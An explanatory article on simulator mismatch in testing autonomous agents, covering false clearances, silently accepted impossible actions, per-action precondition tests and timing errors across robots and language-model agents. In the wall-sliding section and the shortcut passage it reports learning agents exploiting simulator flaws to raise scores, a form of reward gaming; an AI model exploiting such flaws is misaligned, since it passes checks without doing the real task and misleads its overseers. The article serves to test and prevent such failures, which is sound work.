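# Simulator mismatch in testing autonomous agents: why a simulated success can hide a real failure

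## What a simulated pass says about an autonomous agent

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions over many steps to reach a goal. Examples include warehouse robots, delivery drones and language-model agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks by calling software tools or controlling devices. Before deploying an agent, developers usually test it in a simulator, a program that imitates the warehouse, airspace or booking system where the agent will work. A simulated crash does no real damage, and developers can repeat the same run a thousand times. If the agent completes its task, the run counts as a pass.

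Simulator mismatch is any difference between the simulator and the real system that changes the outcome of an agent's test. It does the most damage when the agent passes in the simulator but would fail on the real system. How this happens depends on what the agent does and how the simulator responds.

### How an agent plans and checks its actions

An agent's planning logic chooses its actions. It works from a goal, a set of beliefs (statements about the world that may be wrong) and rules about what each action requires and changes. The classic form of these rules comes from STRIPS, a planner that the Stanford Research Institute wrote around 1970 for a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes each action with three entries. The precondition states what must be true before the action can work, the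 "add list" holds the statements that become true afterwards, and the "delete list" holds those that stop being true. Together, the two lists give the action's expected effect. For example, to push a box through a doorway, the robot and the box must be in the same room, and the door must connect that room to the next. Afterwards, both are in the next room.

STRIPS plans backwards from the goal. It searches for an action whose expected effect would achieve the goal, and if that action's precondition does not hold yet, the precondition becomes a new goal. If the task is to fetch a box from the room next door, the plan is to go through the door and then push the box back through it. Nothing has moved yet, and whether the plan works depends on how accurately the rules describe each action's preconditions and effects.

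A second program, PLANEX1, carried out the plan. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) explains that it was needed because a real mechanical device, unlike a simulated one, may not accomplish what the plan intended, and its sensors may give it wrong information. For each point in the plan, PLANEX1 works out the smallest set of statements that must hold for the remaining steps to succeed. Before every action, it tests these sets, starting from the end of the plan. If the last set holds, the task is done. If an earlier one holds, the robot takes the step that follows it, which can mean repeating a failed step or skipping one that has become unnecessary. If none holds, the program calls the planner again.

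Fikes traces an imagined run in which the robot must push three boxes together, but its model of its surroundings puts one box in the wrong place, omits another and lists a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the omitted box, photographs it and adds it to the model. It then finds empty floor where the model had put the other box and corrects that box's location. The correction shows that two of the boxes are already together, so the robot drops a pushing step. At the closed door, it plans a new route through two other doors. Many later agents have such responses written into their plans as recovery branches, which run only when an action fails ("if the grasp fails, back off and look again").

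The rest of the plan is guaranteed to complete the task if the required statements are true in the robot's actual surroundings and the actions have the effects that the rules list. Monitoring tests the first condition, as far as the sensors reach. The second is an assumption about the world. Runs in a simulator written from the same action rules cannot test it, because the simulator is built to give each action its listed effects.

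Other designs have the same parts under different names. A BDI agent has explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the agent senses and updates its beliefs, deliberates by picking an event and a plan to handle it, then acts and starts over. In a language-model agent, the rules are mostly implicit. An agent that books flights still depends on preconditions, such as a valid date and a logged-in account, but these are spread over the model's training, its instructions and the descriptions of its tools, so nobody can list them all.

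### What the simulator supplies

During a test, the simulator replaces everything outside the agent. It produces the agent's observations (camera images, sensor readings or tool outputs) and determines how the world responds to each action. Baiardi and colleagues add that the simulator also controls time. It advances its own clock and determines which agent runs next, so the simulated world can stand still while an agent deliberates. On the deployed system, the operating system schedules the agents, and time keeps passing while they deliberate. Baiardi and colleagues use "real world" to mean the final production platform, with or without a physical body, so a live payment server counts as real.

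The fourth item is the success checker, the rule that determines from the state of the run whether it passed. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of language models that write programs for robots and laboratories, distinguishes six kinds of judge, from rules over the simulator's internal state to human observers. Rules over internal state may use quantities that the robot cannot observe, such as the exact coordinates of a box. This is convenient for the tester, but any checker can be defective, and this kind often has no counterpart after deployment because nobody can look up a real box's coordinates in memory.

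### Four things called success

*Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment* (Munson, 1971) distinguishes the external world from the robot's internal model of it, and actions from the robot's descriptions of them. A test also records the interface's response and the checker's result. "The grasp succeeded" can therefore mean that the box is in the gripper, that the agent's internal model places it there, that the interface returned a success code, or that the checker passed the run.

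An agent can pass a test in simulation with an action that would fail on a real robot. Suppose a robot arm has to move a box from a table to a shelf. Simulating friction and finger contact takes a lot of computation, so when the gripper closes, the simulator just attaches any box within 3 cm to it. The agent misses, and the gripper closes 2 cm to one side of the box. In the simulator, the box attaches anyway and the arm carries it to the shelf.

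The real arm's fingers close without touching anything. The motor controller still returns "done", because it detects only that the fingers have finished moving. The agent's rule for grasping lists "holding the box" as the expected effect, so the agent adds that to its beliefs, moves the empty gripper to the shelf, opens it and records the task as finished.

| | In the simulator | On the real arm |
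|---|---|---|
| Agent's belief | The box is on the shelf | The box is on the shelf |
| Interface's reply | Done | Done |
| Checker's verdict | Pass | None: the checker needed simulator coordinates |
| What happened | The simulated box is on the shelf | The box is still on the table |

Every entry in the simulator column is correct. The log contains no false statement, and an engineer who read it line by line would find nothing to fix. (A loosely written checker could part company even with the simulated world, for instance by passing a run in which the arm lifts the box and then drops it.)

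If the real gripper also has a pressure sensor in its fingertips, the interface reports the failed grasp, the agent's belief stays accurate and the recovery branch starts. This is an improvement, but the branch has never run, because the simulated grasp never failed. If the branch contains a bug, such as retrying forever at the same wrong spot, the simulated tests will not have caught it before deployment.

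### When the simulated and the real outcome differ

If a team runs a scenario once in simulation and once on the real system, and checks both runs for the same property, the two verdicts can combine in four ways.

| | Real run passes | Real run fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated run passes | Correct pass | False clearance |
| Simulated run fails | False alarm | Correct failure |

A false alarm wastes engineering time and can keep a team from releasing an agent that was fit for use. After a false clearance, the team releases the agent because it passed, and the failure then does its harm among real shelves, customers or aircraft.

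A false clearance is also harder to notice than a false alarm. Engineers open the log of a failed run, so they have a fair chance of discovering a false alarm, but hardly anyone investigates a pass. Repeated debugging makes this imbalance worse, because revising an agent until the simulator shows no failures removes the failures the simulator can show and leaves any remaining false clearances among the passes. Only a real run exposes them, and Li and colleagues note that developers rarely measure whether a simulated pass transfers to real runs.

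Roboticists met this problem early. *Artificial Life and Real Robots*, which Brooks wrote for a December 1991 conference, discussed the difficulty of moving programs from simulated robots to physical ones. In a later experiment, *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for a small two-wheeled robot in simulation. One controller from a noise-free simulator scored well by circling the arena with turns of exactly ninety degrees, but the real robot never turned by exactly ninety degrees and ended up hitting objects. The researchers scored the match between simulated and real behaviour out of ten. It was best when the simulator's noise equalled the noise they had measured on the robot, and doubling the noise made it worse.

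### Where a mismatch can enter

Robotics has a standard way to sort these differences, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply it to language-model agents. They start from the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of acting step by step. The world is in some state; the agent observes it and picks an action; a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state; a reward function scores the result. The simulator is one such process and the deployed system is another. For an agent π, the gap between them is

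G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π),

where ψ_s and ψ_r are the same performance measure taken in simulation and in reality.

If the measure is the pass rate over a shared set of scenarios, the correct passes cancel, and G equals the number of false clearances minus the number of false alarms, divided by the number of scenarios. An agent with 15 false clearances and 15 false alarms in 100 scenarios has a gap of zero. An agent can therefore have a small gap and still have many wrong passes, and G does not show where they came from. To find out, Liu and colleagues look at four elements of the process.

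The first is what the agent observes. A simulator may give a robot the complete and exact state of the world, while real sensors deliver partial, noisy or late readings. A language-model agent observes text, and real text contains typos, irrelevant material and languages other than English. Liu and colleagues reproduce error rates from Luo and colleagues' *Lost in Execution* (2026), which tested tool calls in several languages. When the request changed from English to Chinese, the error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% for GPT-5 and from 5.5% to 46.5% for Qwen3-Next-80B. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese where the tool accepted only English. All five models compared made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, which suggests that weak comprehension was not the main cause. An English-only test would have missed the problem in all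 five.

The available actions can also differ. Simulated robots often move in coarse steps that execute perfectly, while real motors overshoot, respond late and have limits. A language-model agent acts through tools. A test may offer a few clearly distinct tools, while a company's real systems may offer many that overlap. Liu and colleagues suggest adding decoys to the test, such as a tool that has the same name as the right one but an empty or incorrect description of its parameters.

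The constructed arm's 3 cm rule belongs to the third element, how the world responds. The software equivalent is a simulated tool that always returns a clean answer immediately. Real services time out, reject requests that come too fast, or return incomplete messages. Each of these failures requires a recovery branch that the simulator never triggers.

The last element is how success is scored, which is the job of the reward in training and the success checker in a test. A checker that tests only whether the answer is correct will pass an agent that took ten minutes and ran up fees on an expensive tool when a cheap one would have worked.

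The four elements overlap. Liu and colleagues classify a robot's delayed response as an action mismatch but a service's timeout as a transition mismatch, and they note that a scoring gap can result from the other three. It is also unclear which element to address first. They say mismatch is often most severe in the transition function, but elsewhere they cite evidence that disturbances to the reward cause the largest drops in performance. Their paper is a research agenda and includes no experiment of its own that ranks the four.

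### Valid for which question

The 3 cm rule can still be appropriate, depending on what is being tested. Sargent (2015), in *An Introductory Tutorial on Verification and Validation of Simulation Models*, holds that a simulation model should be as simple as its purpose allows, and that its developers must establish its validity separately for each question it is meant to answer. A model is valid if its output is accurate enough for the intended use, within a margin that the developers should set before they build the model or very soon after they start. A simulator therefore needs fidelity, or closeness to the real system, in the respects on which a given test depends. The attachment rule is a sensible simplification for testing whether the agent moves the boxes in the right order, but not for testing whether the arm can pick up a box, because the rule assumes that it can.

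A model may be valid for a single question under some conditions and invalid under others. The simulated and real grasps will probably agree when the gripper is well centred. They disagree at an offset of 2 cm, and a hundred well-centred trials would not reveal the disagreement. Sargent warns that sufficient accuracy under many conditions does not guarantee validity throughout the range of intended use. He considers the ability to collect data on the real system the most important factor in validation, because the model must be compared with something. A team that has never closed the real gripper slightly off-centre on a real box cannot tell at what offset its 3 cm rule stops being true.

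## Comparing what the plan expects with what the simulator allows

An agent with explicit rules predicts the result of every action before taking it, and the simulator then produces its own result. The two can be compared without a real robot. If they disagree, the rules, the simulator, or both misdescribe the real system. The most dangerous disagreement occurs when an action should fail according to the agent's rules but succeeds in the simulator.

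Most agents try to avoid actions whose preconditions are false. *Implementing BDI Continual Temporal Planning for Robotic Agents* (Zanetti, Dal Moro and colleagues, 2023) describes a BDI agent that checks each action's preconditions before starting it and monitors how it ends. The agent also predicts how the rest of its plan will go by applying each action's listed effects, and looks for another plan if a later precondition will not hold. But the agent relies on its beliefs for all of this, so it will still start an action with a false precondition if the relevant belief is wrong or the world changes between the check and the action.

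### An impossible grasp, step by step

Suppose a robot arm starts its task with a tray left in its gripper, but the agent believes the gripper is empty. The rule for picking up a box requires an empty gripper. If a pick-up fails, the plan's recovery branch has the agent look at the gripper, put down whatever it holds and try again. But the simulator's pick-up function checks only the distance to the box, so it attaches the box to the gripper that already holds the tray and reports success.

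The recovery branch therefore never starts. It would start on a real arm, because fingers clamped around a tray cannot close on a box. The agent adds "holding the box" to its beliefs, which still don't include the tray. The simulated arm now holds both objects, a state no real arm could reach, and every later step starts from there. The arm moves to the shelf, opens its gripper and drops both objects, and the success checker finds the box on the shelf and passes the run. If the next task is to put a second box on that shelf, the tray is in the way and the agent fails at a step whose code is correct, so an engineer could spend a day looking for the bug in the wrong place.

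Other simulators return a success code without changing the simulated world. The agent's beliefs then diverge even from the simulator's state, unless something checks them. *EvoPlan* (2026), a robot planner, checks an action's preconditions and the safety of the route, sends the robot to carry out the action, and then adds the action's listed effects to its model of the world. It does not check whether the particular skill produced those effects.

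*ViPlan* (2025), a benchmark in which a vision-language model judges preconditions from images, describes two ways that wrong judgments can make an agent fail. If the model wrongly judges a precondition false, it blocks an action that the plan needs, and the agent reaches a dead end. If it wrongly judges a precondition true, the agent attempts an invalid action, fails, and may repeat the attempt forever. A simulator that accepts invalid actions hides this loop because the first attempt succeeds.

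The last consequence takes longer to appear. Developers keep changes that raise the pass rate or shorten the runs. Eventually, someone notices that a run finishes faster if the arm picks up three boxes in a row and puts them all down together. The tests still pass, so the developers remove the put-down steps between boxes from the plan. An agent that learns by trial and error can find the same shortcut without any developer noticing. The agent then depends on the simulator's error, so when someone corrects the simulator, the agent will start failing tests and the correction will seem to have broken it.

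### How many missions need recovery

Suppose a real grasp fails 8% of the time and a mission needs 12 grasps. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 12 grasps succeed on the first attempt is 0.92¹², or about 37%. The other 63% of missions need the recovery branch at least once, but a simulator in which every grasp succeeds never runs it.

The real success rate then depends on code the tests have not run. Let r be the probability that the recovery branch recovers a failed grasp. Each grasp succeeds, with or without recovery, with probability 0.92 + 0.08r, so if nothing else goes wrong, the mission succeeds with probability (0.92 + 0.08r)¹².

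| Share of failed grasps that recovery rescues | Real missions that succeed | Simulated missions that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100% |
| Half | 61% | 100% |
| 90% | 91% | 100% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

Real failures are rarely independent. A slippery box may fail repeatedly while other boxes cause no trouble. Fewer missions then need recovery than the formula predicts, but recovery is less likely to work in those that do. The formula is still a useful warning, and the remedy starts with counting how often each recovery branch ran across the test suite. Fault injection can then trigger any branch that never ran.

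### Where silent acceptance comes from

Silent acceptance occurs when a simulator reports success for an action that should have failed. The simplest cause is a missing precondition check. A programmer has to code what a simulated action changes, or nothing would happen on the screen. Checking whether the action is possible takes extra work, and leaving out the check causes no error message.

*BeSimulator* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes that test a separate step. It uses a language model to simulate a robot's behaviour in text. Before working out what an action changes, the model lists the action's necessary conditions, finds the facts each one depends on, and checks whether they all hold. For example, to pick up a toy, the robot must be able to reach it and must have a free gripper. The second condition would have caught the problem with the tray. However, the list comes from the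 language model's general knowledge, so any condition missing from the list goes unchecked.

If the deployed system is itself software, developers can reuse its checks in the simulator. *AIvilization v0* (2026), a simulated society of agents, previews each agent's planned actions with the same feasibility checks that the platform enforces, such as whether the agent has enough materials and money. Developers can't do this for a real gripper, because its limits are physical and there is no code to reuse.

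Attaching objects to the gripper instead of simulating the grasp is another common source of mismatch. *HomeRobot* (2023), a benchmark in which a robot fetches household objects, uses a much looser rule than the constructed arm's 3 cm. If the robot activates its gripper with the object in view and its hand within 0.8 m, the simulator snaps the object into the gripper. *HomeRobot* acknowledges that it does not simulate grasping, and the real robot runs a separate grasping program, so simulated runs leave the grasping code untested.

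The developers also tried a stricter rule in simulation, under which the arm must reach the object without hitting anything. A simple grasping program reached the object in 79% of attempts, but only 47% were free of collisions. On the real robot, two versions of the agent each found the object in 14 of 20 runs. One version picked it up in seven of those runs and the other in nine.

A simulator with a physics engine can still have this problem. *CLASH* (2026), a paper on simulating collisions, describes a task in which an object looks stable in simulation, yet a single strike can knock it out of its safe zone.

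Some simulators report commands back as results. ros2_control, a framework that connects robot software to motors and sensors, can replace the hardware with mock components for testing. According to ros2_control's *Mock Components*, these copy each command exactly into the measured state by default, so a joint commanded to move to 90 degrees then reads 90 degrees, even if a table would have blocked the real joint. The documentation recommends the mocks for checking that the software's parts connect properly. Developers can also turn the copying off, to imitate hardware that has stopped sending feedback, or add a fixed offset to the readings.

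What this does to a grasp depends on how the agent recognises success. If it checks whether the fingers reached their commanded position, every grasp succeeds. If it checks whether the fingers stopped early because a box blocked them, every grasp fails. (A success checker that reads the gripper command instead of the box has a similar weakness.)

The same thing happens with software tools. A developer testing a travel-booking agent might write a stand-in for the payment service that approves every card, including expired ones. The agent should respond to a rejected card by asking for another, but the stand-in never rejects one. The stand-in may be a single line of code that the developer wrote to get another test running.

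### Sliding along walls

A learning agent can exploit silent acceptance without explicit rules. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found a case in Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation. Their agents moved in 25 cm steps. When a step ran into a wall, Habitat let the agent slide along the wall to a new position instead of stopping it. Several other simulators do the same, because sliding gives human players smooth control.

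The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards for its actions. Their performance measure gave more credit for shorter paths. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from start to end, so sliding around a corner counted as a direct cut through the wall. The agents learned to push into obstacles and take shortcuts through space that no robot could enter. These shortcuts failed on the real robot, whose bump sensors made it stop on contact. The researchers then changed the simulator so that they could switch sliding off.

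Sliding was still on by default years later, when Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf measured its effect in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025). Their agents received a photograph and had to stop within a metre of where it was taken. One published design succeeded in 83.6% of simulated episodes when trained and tested with sliding, but the same trained agent succeeded in 54.6% when tested without it. It failed mainly by running out of time, usually because it had got stuck far from the goal. Monaci and colleagues think it got stuck because it had learned to slide.

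But when they trained that design without sliding from the start, it reached only 31.7%. Training with sliding had produced the better agent, even when both were tested without it. Monaci and colleagues suggest that an agent trained without sliding gets stuck so often that it rarely sees the goal, and so learns little about recognising it. A second design, whose vision system they had trained beforehand, showed the opposite pattern. Tested without sliding, it scored 81.7% if it had trained without sliding and 59.5% if it had trained with it. A permissive simulator can therefore be a reasonable place to train some agents, but they still need to be tested in a stricter one. All of these success rates were measured in simulation, not on a real robot.

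### Testing one action at a time

A team can look for silent acceptance before it runs any missions. The procedure has four steps, which the team repeats for each action.

1. List the action's preconditions and expected effects. A planner's rules already contain them. For a language-model agent, someone has to collect them from the tool descriptions and the real service's documentation.
2. Set up one state in which every precondition holds. Then, for each precondition, set up a state in which only that one is false. If two are false at once, a refusal does not show which check caused it.
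3. Send the action directly to the simulator, bypassing the agent.
4. Compare the simulator's reply, and the state it produces, with the prediction from the rules. The state matters because the reply can be "success" when nothing has moved.

The third step is necessary because many agents screen out the actions that the test needs. *PSALM-V* (2025), a planning system that uses a language model, checks the first five actions of each proposed sequence against its current rules and replaces any that break them. This is sensible, but ordinary runs will therefore seldom show how the simulator handles a forbidden action.

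For the constructed arm, part of the result might look like this.

| State before the pick-up | Rules predict | Simulator produces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every precondition holds | Box held | Box held | Agreement |
| The gripper already holds a tray | Failure | Box held | Silent acceptance |
| The gripper is 2 cm off-centre | Failure | Box held | Silent acceptance |
| The box exceeds the arm's weight limit | Failure | Failure | Agreement |
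| Every precondition holds, and the box stands close to a wall | Box held | Failure | Wrongful refusal |

In the last row, the simulator gives the box a collision shape that is slightly too large, so the box appears to be jammed against the wall. A refusal is wrongful when the real system would have carried out the action.

An action with four preconditions needs five test states, so an agent with 20 such actions needs 100. Testing every pair of false preconditions adds six states per action, or another 120. Numerical preconditions need tests on both sides of their limits. If a precondition allows the gripper to be up to 1 cm off-centre, the team should try 0.9 cm and 1.1 cm, then increase the offset until the action fails in the simulator. This will reveal the simulator's 3 cm limit even if nobody remembers setting it.

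Actions that sometimes fail need repeated runs. *IPC-GraspSim* (2021), which compares simulated grasps with physical ones, uses several trials because errors in the estimated position, the robot's control and friction can make the same intended grasp end differently. If real grasps fail 8% of the time, an accurate simulator would still produce 12 successes in a row about 37% of the time, so a dozen successful grasps prove little. Fifty in a row would happen only about 1.5% of the time.

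The procedure finds only disagreements about conditions that someone has listed. *Simulation to Rules* (2025) searches more broadly by comparing a vision-language model that simulates the results of actions with a set of planning rules. It takes random action sequences that work in either one and runs them in the other, which can expose a condition missing from the rules. But if wet cardboard tears in the real gripper, and neither the rules nor the simulator represents wet cardboard, both will predict a successful grasp and the comparison will not reveal the failure.

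### Deciding which side is wrong

A disagreement alone does not show whether to correct the plan or the simulator. When the plan expects success and the simulator reports failure, the plan is often at fault. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) had a language model write planning rules and examined 27 errors from failed trials. It traces most of those that appeared in simulation to missing or incorrect preconditions or effects. For instance, one rule for putting down an object omitted the condition that the robot must be holding it. The simulator correctly rejected that action, whereas the oversized collision shape in the table is an error in the simulator.

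*SCOPE* (2026) first uses a validator to step through a plan according to the rules. If the plan is inconsistent, the validator reports the number of the failing action and the conditions it violates. *SCOPE* then runs the plan in the simulator. If a plan passes the validator but fails in the simulator, the first action with an unexpected result is where to look for the disagreement between them.

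Both *SCOPE* and *Simulation to Rules* then use the simulated results to revise the planning rules. This makes sense if the simulator is accurate, or if the agent will only work inside it, as in a game. If the agent will work in a real warehouse, these revisions can copy the simulator's errors into the rules. The tray test would wrongly suggest that picking up a box does not require an empty gripper, and an automatic repair could delete the correct rule that it does.

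The decision therefore needs evidence from outside both the plan and the simulator, ideally from the real system. A single trial may settle an all-or-nothing condition, such as whether a gripper already holding a tray can pick up a box. If the real arm fails, the rule stays and the simulator needs a new check, but if it succeeds, the rule is too strict. A condition that depends on a small distance or on friction needs several trials. If a trial is too dangerous or expensive, the team can consult the manufacturer's weight limit, the payment service's list of error codes or logs from earlier deployments. Until the team has evidence, it should not count simulated passes that depend on the disputed action.

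### Separating agent errors from impossible tasks

Similar doubts arise when the agent fails a whole task in simulation. Wang and colleagues sort failed plans into two groups. A plan has "bad logic" if it fails because an action's real precondition is false, such as cleaning a book without holding the rag. It is "unreachable" if its actions are all possible but do not achieve the goal, as when the robot picks up the rag and the book and then stops. A better plan might succeed in both cases, but neither label identifies a task that no plan could complete, such as a delivery when a pallet blocks the only route.

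*Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) introduces AIProbe, a tool for identifying such tasks. Differential testing gives the same input to two independent systems and compares the results. AIProbe compares the agent with a search planner that can use the same actions but has no access to the agent's model or training.

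AIProbe first generates varied environments from a list of adjustable parameters, such as the size of a grid or the number of obstacles. It uses Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into equal intervals and draws values from every interval, so the samples cover the full range without requiring every combination. AIProbe chooses start and goal states in the same way. The planner then looks for any sequence of actions that reaches the goal safely, learning what each action does by trying it in the simulator. AIProbe records an agent error if the planner succeeds and the agent fails, and an environment error if the planner finds no safe sequence.

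Mehta and colleagues generated 10,000 tasks per random seed in each of five simulated domains. In one domain, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on lava. On average, 6,815 of these tasks had no safe solution, and an agent with an accurate model solved all of the remaining 3,185. All of its failures came from the environment, so retraining it would not have helped. When the researchers removed the lava from the agent's model, the agent failed about 2,138 of the solvable tasks.

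In an aircraft collision-avoidance domain, only about 25 tasks were impossible, and the unaltered agent failed about 263 of the others. Agents with deliberately damaged models failed fewer of these tasks, between 96 and 125 on average, because they flew faster and so avoided collisions. The number of errors an agent makes is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of its model.

The researchers compared AIProbe with two earlier tools that search for failures by altering test inputs. In the aircraft domain, AIProbe found about 54 distinct failures, while the other tools found 9 and 17. In the lava domain, one of the earlier tools found more than 213,000, while AIProbe found about 6,800. The earlier tools had up to 12 hours per seed and tried far more than 10,000 configurations, so the tools can't be ranked by these totals alone.

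The planner needs a simulator in which the same action always has the same result. One of the five domains, a walking robot, used a physics engine with small numerical variations, so AIProbe could count the robot's failures but not attribute them to a cause. The search can also take too long. In a version of the game *Flappy Bird*, about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks reached the 90-minute time limit without an answer.

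AIProbe also has no independent check on the simulator. In the tray example, its planner would find that the simulated arm can pick up a box with a full gripper, and AIProbe would classify the task as possible. If the agent detected the tray and correctly refused the grasp, AIProbe would record an agent error. If the simulator instead wrongly rejected an action, a possible task could look impossible. A team should therefore test the individual actions first, and trust AIProbe's classification only for tasks whose actions behave the same way in the simulator as on the real system.

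## Running the deployed program with realistic timing

A simulated pass can be wrong even if every action behaves the same way in the simulator as on the real system. The team may have tested a different version of the agent from the one it deploys. Or the simulated clock may have stopped while the agent was deliberating, so a decision that would be too late on the real system arrived on time.

### Three ways to put an agent in a simulator

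Code for a real robot often cannot run in a simulator unchanged, because it reads the computer's clock, opens network connections and sends commands to motor drivers. Baiardi and colleagues sort the usual workarounds for BDI agents into three groups.

Some developers add simulation features to the agent framework, the software that runs the agents' plans. Jason, a belief-desire-intention (BDI) framework, has a mode that runs one reasoning cycle for each agent at every step. The agents' code stays the same, but all the agents run at the same rate, unlike independent robots.

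Other teams rewrite the agent inside a general-purpose simulator, whose built-in agents are usually simpler than BDI agents. They then have to maintain two programs. If someone changes a recovery branch in one and forgets the other, the agent they test is no longer the agent they deploy.

Developers can also keep the framework and the simulator separate and synchronise them. The agents' code again stays the same, but the synchronisation rule can hide an assumption about timing. Baiardi and colleagues discuss one design in which simulated time advances only after every agent is idle, so no agent can decide too late.

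Baiardi and colleagues instead had the Alchemist simulator directly run the same agent code that runs outside it. If the deployed agents then fail in a way the tests missed, a mistranslated plan cannot be the cause, so developers can look at the simulator's model of the environment and at how it schedules the agents.

### What has to be replaceable

The same code can run in both the deployed system and the simulator only if it accesses everything outside itself through an interface that has a version for each. Baiardi and colleagues list what this interface must cover.

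| The agent needs | Deployed version | Simulated version | Risk if the agent bypasses the interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | System clock | Simulated clock | Timeouts expire at the wrong moment |
| Randomness | Ordinary random numbers | Numbers from a fixed seed | Engineers cannot repeat a failed run |
| Perception | Sensors or live data | Simulated readings | The agent reacts to the wrong world |
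| Action | Motors or live services | Changes to the simulated world | A test charges a real customer's card |
| Messages | Network | Delivery with chosen delays and losses | Results depend on the office network |

Clock errors are easy to make and can spoil a whole mission, as one did for Boeing's Starliner capsule in 2019. *aerial-autonomy-stack* (Panerati, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2026) describes drone software that runs faster than real time in simulation. Every component has to follow the simulated clock. If one still follows the computer's clock, the program that estimates the drone's position may reject its sensor data, which makes the drone unstable.

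That would be a false alarm, but the same mistake can also hide a fault. At 20 times real speed, a ten-minute mission takes 30 seconds. A one-minute timeout measured by the computer's clock then never expires, so the recovery branch it should trigger never runs.

A fixed seed lets engineers replay a failure while they look for its cause, but some simulators give different results on repeated runs even with the same seed.

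### How much happens in one step

A BDI agent senses, deliberates and acts, and on a real robot each phase takes time. The simulator's designers have to decide how much of this cycle runs as one uninterrupted event. In the coarsest setting, one event runs a full cycle for every agent. A finer setting runs one agent's whole cycle per event, and a finer one still runs a single phase. (Splitting the phases further makes no difference that an outside observer could see.)

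Suppose two warehouse robots need the same charging dock. Each checks whether the dock is free, decides to use it and then reserves it. If the simulator runs whole cycles, the first robot reserves the dock before the second checks, so the second waits. If it runs single phases, both robots can find the dock free before either reserves it, and both set off. This is a race, a fault that depends on the order of events. Neither of the coarser settings can produce this order, however often the team repeats the test.

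The coarser settings also remove stale observations. Suppose a vehicle moving at 1 m/s senses its position, takes 0.6 s to choose a command and needs another 0.2 s to send it to the motors. When the command takes effect, the data are 0.8 s old and the vehicle is 0.8 m past the position it sensed. In a simulator that treats this cycle as instantaneous, the error is zero. A vehicle that must stop 0.5 m short of a shelf would therefore pass the test in simulation but hit the real shelf.

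Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, use the term "action age" for the time from the observation until the action takes effect, including any wait after the agent has decided. Adding an average delay to the simulator may not be enough, because delays vary from cycle to cycle. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) notes that the worst delay, rather than the average, often determines whether a racing car stays stable.

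### A drone formation that held only in coarse simulation

Baiardi and colleagues compared the three settings with one leader drone and 16 followers. The leader flew in a circle of 5 m radius, taking 600 seconds per lap. The followers responded to its messages and had to form an evenly spaced ring around it, 2.5 m away. The researchers deliberately wrote a simple program that relied on closely synchronised agents. They ran each configuration with 100 random seeds for 1,500 simulated seconds and added up the squared distances between the followers and their ideal positions.

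In the coarsest setting, every drone completed one cycle per second. In the other two, the drones averaged one or two cycles per second (1 Hz or 2 Hz), with varying amounts of drift (random variation in the rate). The phase-level setting also gave deliberation and action random durations, which averaged one second each at 1 Hz and half a second each at 2 Hz.

Without drift, the formation was stable at both 1 Hz and 2 Hz in the two coarser settings. In phase-level simulation, it broke down at 1 Hz but stayed stable at 2 Hz. A team using only the coarser settings would have approved the program for drones that run at 1 Hz.

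Drift made the whole-cycle setting more informative. When the standard deviation of the rate was half its mean, that setting also showed the formation failing at 1 Hz. At 0.7 times the mean, the whole-cycle and phase-level results differed even at 2 Hz. A team that can't split the cycle can therefore start by adding irregular timing, which is an easy improvement but doesn't expose every problem.

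The researchers chose the phase durations rather than measuring them on a drone. Doubling the rate also halved the durations, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of deciding more often from the benefit of deciding faster.

The study's main limitation is its "real" run, which executed the same agent code as concurrent threads on a desktop computer. No physical drone flew, and software calculated the positions and delivered the messages. The error did not settle towards zero, which Baiardi and colleagues take as support for the phase-level results. But the threads ran as fast as the processor allowed, so the run did not reproduce the 1 Hz or the 2 Hz setting. Faster cycles had helped in simulation, so the errors on the desktop may have had another cause.

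### Simulators that wait for the agent

Many single-agent simulators have a similar fault, because they stop the world while the agent deliberates. In synchronous mode, the driving simulator CARLA pauses the world after sending sensor data, and *Pylot* (2021) notes that the agent's commands then take effect instantly.

*SWIFT* (2026) tested driving in CARLA with the simulation still running during the delay before each command. The car held its previous steering, throttle and brakes until the new command took effect. With a delay of 500 ms, the driving score was 50.24 out of 100. At 1,000 ms, it was 11.32, and the car completed fewer than 1% of its routes successfully. The delay also set the interval between decisions, so a longer delay made commands less frequent as well as later.

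Language-model agents can take far longer than a second to make a decision. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Gym-Anything-RT*, tested them on 100 small computer games, such as entering a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 48% when they ran 16 times slower and 75% when they paused while it made each decision. Setting the model to reason more raised its pass rate from 58% to 75% with pausing, but only from 8% to 9% at normal speed.

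Pausing can also make a team choose the wrong agent. Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, which took about half a second. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game when the games paused. When the games kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. No model in their main comparison averaged more than 16.62, so speed alone did not make an agent good.

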